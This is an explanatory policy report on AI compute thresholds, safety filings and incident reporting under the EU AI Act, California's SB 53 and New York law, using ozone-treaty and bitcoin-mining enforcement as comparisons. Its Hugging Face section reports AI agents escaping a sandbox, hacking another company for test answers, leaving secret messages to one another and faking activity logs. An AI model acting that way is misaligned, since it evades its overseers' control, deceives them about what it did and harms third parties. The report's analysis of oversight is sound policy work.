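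*Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby et al., 2019) narrowed down the source. Stations on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma recorded spikes of CFC-11 when the wind blew from a region with high emissions, and computer models of the weather traced the air's path. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This accounted for at least 40% to 60% of the global increase. Large parts of the world had no station close enough to locate the rest.

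The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, contacted Chinese foam makers in 2018 and reported that 18 companies in 10 provinces admitted using CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternative. China inspected factories, seized CFC-11 and closed illegal production sites.

In 2021 Montzka and colleagues used the same measurements to report that global emissions had fallen by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, and Park and colleagues found that emissions from eastern China had returned to their level before the increase. Illegal producers had gone unnoticed for about five years, but they couldn't hide their emissions by using a foreign address.

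### Replacements that warm the climate

The ozone treaty also had an unintended effect. Many manufacturers replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine and barely harm ozone but trap a lot of heat. Over a century, a kilogram of HFC-134a, common in car air conditioners, warms the planet about 1,400 times as much as a kilogram of carbon dioxide.

This was a better trade than most regrettable substitutions, because CFC-12, the gas that HFC-134a replaced in cars, causes several times more warming per kilogram and also destroys ozone. *The importance of the Montreal Protocol in protecting climate* (Velders et al., 2007) estimated that by 2010 the treaty would be preventing five to six times as much warming pollution each year as the first targets of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. The danger was that HFC use would grow as billions of people in hot countries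 began to buy air conditioners. In 2009 Velders and colleagues projected that, without new limits, HFC emissions in 2050 could equal 9% to 19% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions.

Members responded with the Kigali Amendment in 2016. It requires rich countries to cut HFCs by 85% by 2036 and most poorer countries to cut them by 80% by 2045. India and some other hot countries have until 2047 to reach 85%. Full compliance could avoid up to half a degree Celsius of warming by 2100. The amendment reuses the original treaty's fund and its limits on trade with non-members. It came almost 30 years after that treaty, but governments could add HFCs to a system that already worked.

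Reporting is still a weak point. China and India reported that they had almost eliminated emissions of HFC-23, a by-product of making another refrigerant. But *Increase in global emissions of HFC-23 despite near-total expected reductions* (Stanley et al., 2020) found that global emissions in 2018 were the highest on record.

### Why mining was harder to contain

| | Bitcoin mining | CFCs |
|---|---|---|
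| Moving the equipment | Machines can travel by truck or ship and restart within weeks | Large chemical plants are slow and costly to move, though small illegal ones are possible |
| Producers | Many miners, but three companies make almost all the machines | A few large chemical companies made most of the supply |
| Substitutes | None that Bitcoin's users have accepted | Available for most uses within a few years |
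| Detection | Total computing power is visible, but miners can hide their location | Emissions show up in the air, and scientists can trace them if a station is close enough |
| Membership | One country acted alone, with a few others restricting mining later | Every UN member belongs |

The small number of companies making mining machines mattered less than it could have, because China banned mining but not the manufacture of the machines. The CCAF's survey found that Bitmain, MicroBT and Canaan had made more than 99% of the machines in use. All three began in China, so the Chinese government could have limited the worldwide supply of new machines, but the manufacturers kept exporting. Controls on the manufacturers would still have left millions of existing machines running, and foreign chipmakers might eventually have replaced the lost supply.

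Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, replaced mining in 2022 with a method that uses over 99% less electricity. But de Vries and colleagues saw a negligible chance of Bitcoin doing the same, and no government can order the whole network to switch. By contrast, CFC users mostly wanted cold food and soft foam, and they could get both without CFCs.

Mining machines are also easier to move than the power supply they need, and so are AI chips, which are just as easy to ship. A miner needs a site with a large grid connection, which may explain why so many went to places that already had spare capacity. Companies can also convert such sites to other uses, and Philpot reports that mining companies have announced more than $70 billion in contracts to host AI and other heavy computing.

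Because the two cases differ in all five ways, they can't show how much each condition mattered. A closer comparison is within China, where the same government faced illegal CFC-11 production and covert mining within a few years of each other. CFC-11 emissions from eastern China fell back to their old level within about two years of the first public evidence, while covert mining was still going on five years after the ban. A foam maker could switch to a legal chemical at a modest extra cost and stay in business, but a bitcoin miner who obeyed the ban had to close or leave. Foreign scientists could also measure whether the CFC-11 crackdown had worked, and other treaty members had a reason to ask. No treaty obliged China to stop mining, and outsiders checking for it had to rely on addresses that miners could change.

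## AI compute thresholds: what they count and what they miss

Training compute, like tonnage in Europe's chemical law, is an easily measured proxy for danger. It is the better proxy, because a model trained with ten times as much compute is usually more capable, and a more capable model can do more harm. But the connection is loose, and developers keep finding ways to improve models without longer training runs.

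### Counting the operations in two models

The usual estimate of training compute is 6 × parameters × tokens. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. For each token, the model uses each parameter in about two operations, one multiplication and one addition. The training software then works backward through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more operations per parameter.

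In July 2024, Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters that it had trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. The estimated training compute is therefore 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. That is almost four times the EU's threshold of 10^25 but 38% of the 10^26 threshold in the American state laws.

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released that December, has more parameters, 671 billion, but uses only about 37 billion of them for any one token, so the formula counts 37 billion. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the total is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU threshold and 3% of the American one. Mistakenly counting all 671 billion parameters would give 6 × 10^25 and place the model well above the EU threshold.

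In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 outperformed Llama 3.1 405B on most benchmarks, although V3 used less than a tenth of the training compute. Under the EU AI Act, Llama is presumed to pose a systemic risk, but DeepSeek-V3 is not. Both are far above 10^23 operations, the European Commission's rough guide to which models count as general-purpose and are subject to the Act's lighter duties.

No standard method exists for measuring training compute. Heim and Koessler (*Training Compute Thresholds*, 2024) think the details of the method matter little, because the compute used in the largest training runs has been growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, growth makes up for a 20% counting error in about seven weeks. This should reassure a regulator looking at the whole industry, but it is less helpful to a company that estimates its compute at 9.5 × 10^25 operations and needs to know whether a law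 with a 10^26 threshold applies.

Officials could check the compute a developer reports against its hardware. Cloud companies already record how many chips a customer uses and for how long, because they bill for it. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that regulators in the EU, the United States and Britain all relied on developers' own figures and had no independent technical check. Software can recognize AI training from a data center's power and network use with 95% accuracy when customers cooperate, but nobody has systematically tested it on customers who are trying to hide what they are doing.

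### Fine-tuning and later developers

The formula describes pre-training, the long first run in which a model learns from a huge body of general text. Developers then fine-tune the model on selected examples and apply reinforcement learning, in which software rewards the model for good answers. California's SB 53 counts the computation used for both of these steps and for any other material modification, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The EU's AI Act also counts the computation used to generate synthetic data, meaning training examples written by an AI model.

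Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training compute. They argue that the research linking compute to performance measured pre-training alone, that fine-tuning usually adds about 1% to the total, and that recounting after every small change would be impractical. Yet they cite estimates that changes made after pre-training can improve performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute.

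Leading developers have also put much more computation into reinforcement learning since 2024, so the broader count is now the safer choice. If a company uses 6 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and another 5 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, its model exceeds the American threshold only because the law counts both.

The rules are looser for companies that modify someone else's model. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, such a company generally takes on a provider's duties only if its changes use more than a third of the original model's training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times the total training compute of DeepSeek-V3. SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the computation the developer itself has used or intends to use, so a company that fine-tunes another firm's frontier model probably isn't one.

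These rules spare thousands of small firms from reporting trivial changes. But the amount of computation used is a poor guide to what a change does. Fine-tuning that weakens a model's safeguards may use far less computation than fine-tuning that improves its contract writing.

### A first filter and its critics

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds as a first filter. The amount of compute used to train a model is known early, and an outside party such as a cloud company can check it without seeing any trade secrets. A threshold also exempts most small developers, since large training runs are expensive. A company could stay below the threshold by using less compute, but this would generally make its model less capable and therefore less dangerous. They would use the threshold to determine which models a developer must report and test, and the test results to determine what safeguards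 each model needs. They think most AI rules shouldn't depend on compute.

Including a harmless model under a compute threshold by mistake does little harm, because its developer only has to send a notice and run some tests. Missing a dangerous model is more serious, because officials may never examine it. If 20 models are dangerous and the threshold catches 16, even perfect testing will miss the other four.

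The EU partly addresses this problem by letting the Commission designate a model below the 10^25 threshold as posing systemic risk on other grounds, such as how many businesses use it. California has no equivalent. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators narrowed SB 53 to satisfy its opponents, in part by excluding models below the compute threshold and removing the attorney general's power to update the law's definitions by regulation.

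Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in 2024. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reports that Hooker calls them shortsighted because the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, and more compute doesn't always mean more risk. Capability also depends on how people use a model after training. Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker's paper lacks nuance about what thresholds are supposed to do.

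Both sides accept that compute is a crude measure, so they mostly disagree about how much a law should rely on it. A crude measure may be good enough if crossing the threshold leads only to a notice and some tests. SB 53 relies on it more, because a model below the threshold is outside the law however well it performs. DeepSeek-V3 appeared only five months after Llama 3.1, which supports Hooker's point about instability.

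### More capability from less training compute

Better algorithms are the most gradual way for capable models to fall below a compute threshold. According to the Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, algorithmic efficiency has often doubled every 16 months. If this continues, a result that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 1.25 × 10^25 in four years. A fixed threshold would then miss models as capable as those it was meant to cover, while still covering older, less efficient ones.

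Developers can also reuse existing models, for example by training a small model on a large model's answers. The small model gains some of the large one's abilities from a smaller training run. The computation used to train the large model probably doesn't count toward the small one's total under either the EU's or California's rules.

A third way is to use more computation each time a model answers, for example by letting it work through a problem at length or make several attempts. Ansari's paper on inference suggests that a capability requiring 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might require only 10^24 in a model that uses more computation to answer. The paper found that none of the thresholds it surveyed took inference into account.

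Inference compute has a built-in limit because someone has to pay for it with every use. If extra reasoning costs $5 a question, ten million questions would cost $50 million, which would deter many mass uses. But a person who needed one dangerous answer might ask only ten questions, and a $50 bill would hardly deter them.

Leading models may already fall below the American threshold. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the company's 2026 Claude models had used less than 10^26 operations. If that figure includes everything California counts, SB 53 doesn't require Anthropic to publish a safety report when it releases one of those models. Anthropic publishes such reports anyway, but a company in its position could legally stop.

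### How many models will be covered

A fixed threshold can also become too broad as computing gets cheaper and more companies can afford large training runs. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) counted about 30 publicly available models above 10^25 operations and two above 10^26 in April 2025, and forecast how many there would be by the end of 2028.

| Threshold | April 2025 | End of 2028, median forecast | 90% range |
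|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 operations | About 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 operations | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

Kumar and Manning began their forecast with all the computation used for AI, which they expected to grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assumed 40% of it would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest would go to inference, research experiments and other uses. They then divided the training share among models of different sizes, following the pattern from 2017 to 2023.

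The number of regulated models could differ from these totals. The totals include models released only in countries such as China, where EU and American rules wouldn't apply. They leave out modified versions of existing models, and the data cover only notable models, such as those with high costs or many users. The forecast for 10^26 also depends on developers continuing to put a large share of their computation into ever bigger training runs. McCandlish's statement suggests that Anthropic may not have done so in 2026, but one company isn't enough to show that the forecast is wrong.

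Kumar and Manning also tested a threshold that moves with the industry, covering every model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest training run so far. Their median forecast was that it would cover 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. A regulator could plan its staffing around that number, whereas the fixed thresholds catch more new models every year.

### The Hugging Face break-in

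In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks and confined them to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. The sandbox could reach the internet only through an internal service that fetched software packages.

According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models found an unknown flaw in that service and moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, to look for the answers to the test. The attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. Hugging Face detected and stopped it without knowing who was responsible.

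Hugging Face disclosed a breach on July 16, and OpenAI said five days later that its models had caused it, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and at least one unreleased, more capable model.

In late August, METR and Redwood Research, two AI research organizations that OpenAI had allowed to investigate, released a report with more details. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, they found that OpenAI's agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack. OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May, but it limited the investigators to 18 days in June and July. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well the company had responded.

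### Why California did not require a report

SB 53 requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at that office, said the hack "did not meet the threshold". He meant the law's four-category definition of an incident, not the compute threshold.

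| Category in SB 53 | Did the break-in qualify? |
|---|---|
| Someone steals, changes or gains access to a model's parameters without permission, causing death or injury | No, nobody was hurt |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | No, the damage was far smaller |
| The developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury | No, nobody was hurt |
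| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Disputed |

The fourth category excludes deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED reports that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and the wording supports their reading. OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking inside a closed environment, not to see whether its models would deceive the company or attack a real business.

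It was also unclear in July whether the models had deceived OpenAI. Arnold and Llerena wrote that the models might simply have used every available means to solve the task, and that nobody outside OpenAI knew whether they had tried to hide what they did. The faked logs make it much easier to argue that the models were deceptive, but METR and Redwood reported those logs after Snow had spoken.

Arnold and Llerena considered the remaining requirement, that the incident demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", the hardest to meet. The break-in caused little financial damage, and although it revealed a dangerous ability, so do many ordinary improvements in AI models. The most likely legal reason that no report was due is therefore that nobody was hurt, and the one category without an injury or damage requirement needs proof of a higher risk of catastrophe. This reading of SB 53 is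 defensible, but a model that escapes its developer's network and hacks another company could also reasonably count as evidence of a higher catastrophic risk.

Another problem with the definition is that a developer has to report the details of an incident only if it has already concluded that the incident shows a higher risk. Officials need those details to make that judgment themselves. New York and Illinois define critical safety incidents in the same way, so their laws have the same problem.

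SB 53's compute threshold also limits which incidents must be reported. According to the text on CounselStack, a developer's reporting duty covers only incidents "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models". If a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold, helped kill 100 people, SB 53 wouldn't require its developer to report it. Arnold and Llerena's analysis of the Hugging Face incident doesn't depend on compute, so lowering the threshold alone wouldn't have led to a report.

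State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that SB 1047, an earlier bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the incident. SB 1047 might have required a report, but its reporting rule was also limited to incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, so OpenAI could have made a similar argument. The bill's annual outside audits might have helped more, because the auditors would not have needed OpenAI's permission to look.

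### Calls for a broader law

On August 21, 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against a year earlier. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was the first major AI developer to call for changes to the law. OpenAI wants the law to require developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. It also wants stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

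OpenAI's proposed definition covers conduct that could bypass another organization's security and compromise its confidential information. The Hugging Face break-in would clearly qualify, without proof of deception or catastrophic risk. But the definition seems to be based closely on that case, and it might not cover agents that took over a website without reaching confidential data. Mission Local describes a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website in May.

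OpenAI may also gain commercially from stricter rules. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, warns that the changes could protect established developers from newer ones, though he adds that the safeguards may still be necessary. The risk to competitors would be small if the new duties applied only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, as most of SB 53 does according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

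Arnold and Llerena would base incident reporting on what officials can learn. Companies would report an unexpected event that revealed an advanced hacking ability or a security failure, even if it did no harm. They would have more time to file less urgent reports, and regulators could adjust the list of reportable events as they learned which ones matter. This would produce more false alarms than SB 53 does, but a short report on a harmless event is a smaller problem than learning about a dangerous one from the company that was hacked.

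California's government went much further in a review released on November 18, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists the main recommendations. The state would set baseline safety standards for all AI companies instead of letting each one write its own. Companies would need independent testing during training and both before and after release, and would have to report more kinds of incidents. The state could order a company to shut down a model in an emergency, and could limit the use of AI to design its successors.

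Testing during training would address what went wrong at OpenAI more directly than any change to the compute threshold, since one of the models involved had not been released. Standards for "all" companies would also make compute less important, though small developers would object if the standards really covered them. None of this is law yet, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so the legislature and the next governor will decide. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, lists the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

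### Three ways to end up outside the law

Substitution is the most serious weakness of compute thresholds. A capable model trained with little compute is like the bisphenol S that replaced bisphenol A in receipt paper, because both fall outside the rule and do much the same job as what the rule covers. Paper companies switched chemicals partly because of regulation, whereas AI developers already want to use less compute because it is expensive. The laws therefore aren't causing the shift to more efficient models, but they will cover less of the risk as it continues.

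Regulatory arbitrage is a smaller problem. The American duties cost little compared with a training run near the threshold, so few developers would change their plans to avoid them. A developer could stop training at 9.9 × 10^25 operations and lose almost no capability, just as a chemical company can stop selling at 99 tonnes, but one that wanted 5 × 10^26 operations would have to give up 80% of its training compute to stay below the threshold. Splitting the firm in two wouldn't help a large developer much either, because SB 53 adds together the revenue of affiliated companies.

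The threshold will almost certainly become somewhat outdated, but it is hard to say whether it should rise or fall. More efficient algorithms are a reason to lower it, and cheaper computing is a reason to raise it. Heim and Koessler add that experience could show the models covered today pose little risk, which would also favor raising it. Ansari's hardware paper cites a proposal by Erben and colleagues to raise the EU's threshold to 10^26 and review it regularly. The higher threshold would have exempted Llama 3.1 405B from the presumption of systemic risk.

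### Other ways to draw the line

The simplest change would be a lower threshold for large developers. If companies with more than $500 million in revenue had to report on models above 10^25 operations, the American laws would probably cover many of the Claude models that McCandlish described, and small developers would have no new duties. The extra cost would be modest, because these companies already have safety staff and publish similar reports. But a model as efficient as DeepSeek-V3 would still fall below the threshold. Lowering it to 10^24 would cover that model, but also many that raise no concern.

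A trigger based on the company could cover everything a leading developer builds, including unreleased models and models whose abilities come from inference. It would suit cases like the Hugging Face break-in, where the danger arose inside the company before any release. Revenue alone is a poor trigger, because a new laboratory might raise $5 billion from investors and spend it all on research before selling anything. Spending on AI research and computing would be a better test, although regulators would need rules on what counts, and companies could reclassify some of their costs.

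SB 1047 would have combined the 10^26 threshold with a training cost of more than $100 million. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* shows that it would also have covered some fine-tuned models, if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million and exceeded a compute threshold set by a state agency. As computing gets cheaper, a cost test protects small developers, but it also exempts increasingly powerful models because $100 million buys more computation. Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that a focus on the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security". A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold.

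Capability tests come closest to measuring what the laws are meant to address. They could catch an efficient model that a compute threshold would miss, and clear a large but harmless one. But a developer can't test a model before building it, and good tests take time and skilled staff. The tests can also be dangerous, as when OpenAI's models escaped during one. Safety duties that began only after a model failed a test would come too late to make that test safe. Tests are therefore more useful for deciding which safeguards a model needs than for deciding which developers the law covers, as Heim and Koessler also recommend.

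Regular updating would help with any of these triggers. A threshold that follows the largest training run would update itself, but developers couldn't always know in advance whether they were covered. Suppose the threshold is a tenth of the largest run, which used 5 × 10^26 operations. The threshold is then 5 × 10^25. If a competitor announces a run of 2 × 10^27, the threshold rises to 2 × 10^26, and a model trained with 10^26 operations is no longer covered, although it is as dangerous as before.

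California relies on annual recommendations from its Department of Technology to keep its compute threshold current. The first are due by January 1, 2027, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*. The law's preference for simple, verifiable definitions will tend to favor compute. The department can't change the threshold itself, so every update will need a new law. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold without new legislation, but no formula or schedule in the AI Act requires it to.

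## AI registers and safety filings

Most of the duties that AI laws place on developers involve sending documents to an authority or publishing them. China, the EU, New York and California all run such schemes, but only Chinese officials routinely test a model before its release. The other schemes rely mostly on what developers write about themselves, and the offices that receive the documents are small.

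### What developers file, and with whom

| Scheme | What developers file | Who receives it | What the public can see | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, generative AI | A safety assessment, test results and details of the training data | The provincial, then the national Cyberspace Administration | The service, its company and a filing number | Refusal, or an order to stop the service |
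| EU, large general-purpose models | A notice within two weeks that a model meets or will meet the compute threshold | The Commission's AI Office | A list of models with systemic risk | Demands for documents and access; fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue |
| EU, high-risk systems | The developer, the system's purpose and the countries where it is sold | A Commission database that national authorities use | Most entries, but not those for policing and migration | Investigations and fines by national authorities |
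| New York | Owners, offices and contacts; risk summaries; incident reports within 72 hours | DIGIT, part of the state's financial regulator | Names of registered developers; safety frameworks and model reports on company websites | $1,000 a day for not registering; up to $3 million for repeated violations of other duties |
| California | Risk summaries; incident reports within 15 days | The Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | Safety frameworks and model reports on company websites | Up to $1 million per violation |

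China's scheme is the oldest and by far the largest. Since March 2022, a company whose recommendation algorithm could shape public opinion has had to file a description and a self-assessment within ten working days of launch. The rules for generative AI are stricter. Under a 2024 technical standard, companies must write at least 2,000 test questions, and a model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it shouldn't answer. The authorities had accepted 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024 and more than 700 a year later.

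Officials can refuse a filing, so Chinese companies have a strong reason to change their models before they file. But the tests mainly concern what a model says, especially about politics, so a model could pass them and still be good at breaking into computer networks.

The notice that the EU requires for large models is short, and a developer can use it to argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite the compute used to train it. Most leading developers have also signed a voluntary code of practice, under which they send the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model. The AI Office therefore receives more information about these models than the public does.

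New York's registration form mostly covers ownership. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a privately held developer must name everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did in the past five years. A publicly traded developer must name only owners of 50% or more, so it may have no one to name. The law doesn't require the form to list the developer's models. The portal opened on November 10, 2026, according to EconoTimes.

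Officials in New York will learn more from the other filings. Every three months, a large developer must send a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. The developer can follow a different schedule if the office agrees, under the act's final text from the New York State Senate. California imposes the same duty but lets the developer set another reasonable schedule itself, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. Both states keep these summaries confidential.

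In both states, members of the public can also report incidents. New York's office must review every report from a developer but can choose whether to review reports from anyone else.

### The first year of SB 53

California's SB 53 has applied since January 1, 2026, but there is still little public evidence about how well developers follow it. Outsiders can see that a company has published a safety framework, but not whether its engineers follow it. At the August hearing on the Hugging Face break-in, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held it, said, "It’s unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53," according to Mission Local.

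The public also doesn't know how many incidents developers have reported, because the reports are confidential and Cal OES doesn't have to publish its first anonymized summary until January 2027. The total may be very low. The state said the Hugging Face break-in didn't have to be reported, and Mission Local adds that SB 53 didn't cover later incidents at Anthropic and Meta either.

Some of this secrecy came from late changes to the bill. The California State Assembly analysis lists several, including one that removed risk assessments of internally used models from the public reports. Another cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about every 26 minutes.

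Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) similarly argues that SB 53 produces only "disclosure of intent" when catastrophic risks call for verified compliance.

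Whistleblowers can fill part of this gap. The California Legislature's bill bars developers from punishing covered employees who tell the attorney general about a serious danger or a violation of the law. But the late changes also removed this protection for contractors, whom developers often use to test their models.

### Do the frameworks match what companies do?

Researchers have mostly studied the content of companies' AI safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed those of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The best framework earned only about a third of the available points. Most companies did not state how much risk they would accept or what would make them pause development.

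These scores are less damning than they look, because the criteria are much stricter than any American law and the companies wrote their first frameworks voluntarily, before SB 53 existed. The scores still matter because California and New York can't penalize a large developer for making weak promises.

A dispute over OpenAI shows that compliance can depend on how a company words its own safety framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI, which had written the requirement, interpreted it and judged whether the model met it, replied that the wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant the safeguards only for models that could also act on their own for long periods.

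Companies can also limit which of their promises are legally binding. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a framework for complying with the law, separate from its existing safety policy. There may be good legal reasons for having two documents, but a company that does this can keep its more ambitious commitments in the voluntary one and loosen them later with less legal risk.

Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes an argument that companies will face pressure to loosen their safety commitments, because the investors who pay for billion-dollar training runs won't tolerate any that reduce their returns.

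METR and Redwood Research's investigation of OpenAI after the break-in came closest to an independent check on a company's practice, but OpenAI set the terms. An auditor with a legal right of access could also have assessed how well the company's safeguards had worked.

### Who reads the filings

The EU's AI Office gained its main enforcement powers over general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models and fine their developers. Its evaluation unit had 36 people at the time (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Kumar and Manning forecast 165 models above the European compute threshold by the end of 2028. If the unit didn't grow, that would be almost five models per person, up from less than one in April 2025. Not all of these models are sold in Europe, but one thorough evaluation can take several specialists weeks.

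New York's office has barely begun hiring. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reports that Marc Gilman, a former head of compliance at an AI security company, became its deputy director in September. The attorney general's separate unit for bringing penalty cases was still hiring in mid-November.

A small staff may be enough to read all the documents. If ten large developers register, and each sends four risk summaries and publishes three model reports a year, one person could carefully read all 70. Judging whether a summary leaves out something important will be harder for New York, because it takes technical skill and information from inside the company.

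A new research center at Binghamton University may supply some of the expertise. CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (2026) reports that it will examine whether AI systems are secure and whether people can manipulate them into producing dangerous results. The center has $55 million in donations and state funding and will help DIGIT review companies' frameworks, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). But the state's registration rules don't require developers to let the center test unreleased models.

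In California the filings go to the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which is best known for dealing with wildfires and earthquakes. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* notes that the law has suddenly made Cal OES important in governing AI. The state has begun to recruit people who know the subject, including someone who co-wrote *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's guide to carrying out SB 53. But another of the guide's co-writers has gone to Anthropic and one of its advisers to OpenAI, and a state office will struggle to match those companies' pay.

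### Self-classification and older models

Developers largely decide for themselves whether they belong on these registers. In the United States, and for large models in Europe, they count the computing operations used to train their own models. For the EU's high-risk database, they judge what their product does. Software that screens job applicants is normally high-risk, but a developer can claim an exemption if the software performs only a narrow or preparatory task, such as converting résumés to a standard format. A vendor whose product also ranks applicants might be tempted to claim that it only performs such a task.

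To guard against this, the AI Act sensibly requires developers that claim the exemption to enter the system in the database anyway, so officials and journalists can see the claim and challenge it. The Commission proposed dropping this duty in November 2025 to reduce paperwork, but the Council restored it in its version of the bill. Without the duty, officials would have no list of the systems that developers had exempted, and the mistakes would be much harder to find.

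Several of the laws treat older products more leniently. A high-risk system already in use when the EU's rules begin is generally exempt until its design changes significantly, although public authorities must eventually make theirs comply. The EU has postponed most of these rules until December 2027, which gives companies more time to put exempt systems on the market. Large general-purpose models already on the market get a later deadline instead of an exemption, as existing chemicals did under REACH.

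New York requires a model report only for a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. Each large developer must explain in its framework how it decides when a modification is substantial. A developer that updates a model every month could set the threshold so high that no single update meets it, even if the model changes a great deal over a year.

Grandfathering is probably a smaller problem for AI models than it was for American chemicals, because developers usually replace their leading models within a year or two, while a solvent can stay on sale for 50 years. Grandfathering matters more for high-risk systems, because a hospital or an employer may keep the same software for a decade.

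### What a thin register is good for

*Trust but Verify* describes a dilemma for policymakers, who may entrench bad rules if they act too early and leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence that later laws can use. That idea comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended trusting developers while verifying their claims. Supporters of the American laws don't claim that filing makes a model safe.

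A list of contacts also has some value. In the five days between Hugging Face's disclosure of the break-in and OpenAI's admission, an official with three contacts at every large developer could have asked them all whether any of their models had got out. OpenAI might not have known yet, but the question would have given it a reason to check.

The argument about evidence is sound in principle, since Europe's chemical dossiers gave officials data they would otherwise have lacked, even though the dossiers were often poor. But much of the European hazard data is public, whereas the most useful AI filings are confidential, and outside researchers will see only anonymized totals. If six developers report two incidents between them in a year, a summary that protects the companies' identities can't include much detail about what went wrong. Officials can share the full reports with other government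 bodies, so the government will learn more than the public.

The laws also require little that the leading companies weren't already doing. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the more demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. Under New York's act, a developer can meet the reporting duty with the model documentation that many companies already publish. This keeps compliance costs low and makes entrenchment unlikely. Most of the benefit therefore comes from improving the practices of less careful developers and making it harder for careful ones to abandon theirs.

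### From filing to auditing

In September 2026 California passed two laws to create a profession of independent checkers. *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026) now requires state agencies to carry out the laws faster than planned.

The first, SB 813, lets the state certify organizations that examine AI models for safety risks. Using one is voluntary. If someone later sues a developer over harm from its AI, the examination is relevant to the developer's liability but does not settle it (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). The state has until May 1, 2027 to set the certification criteria.

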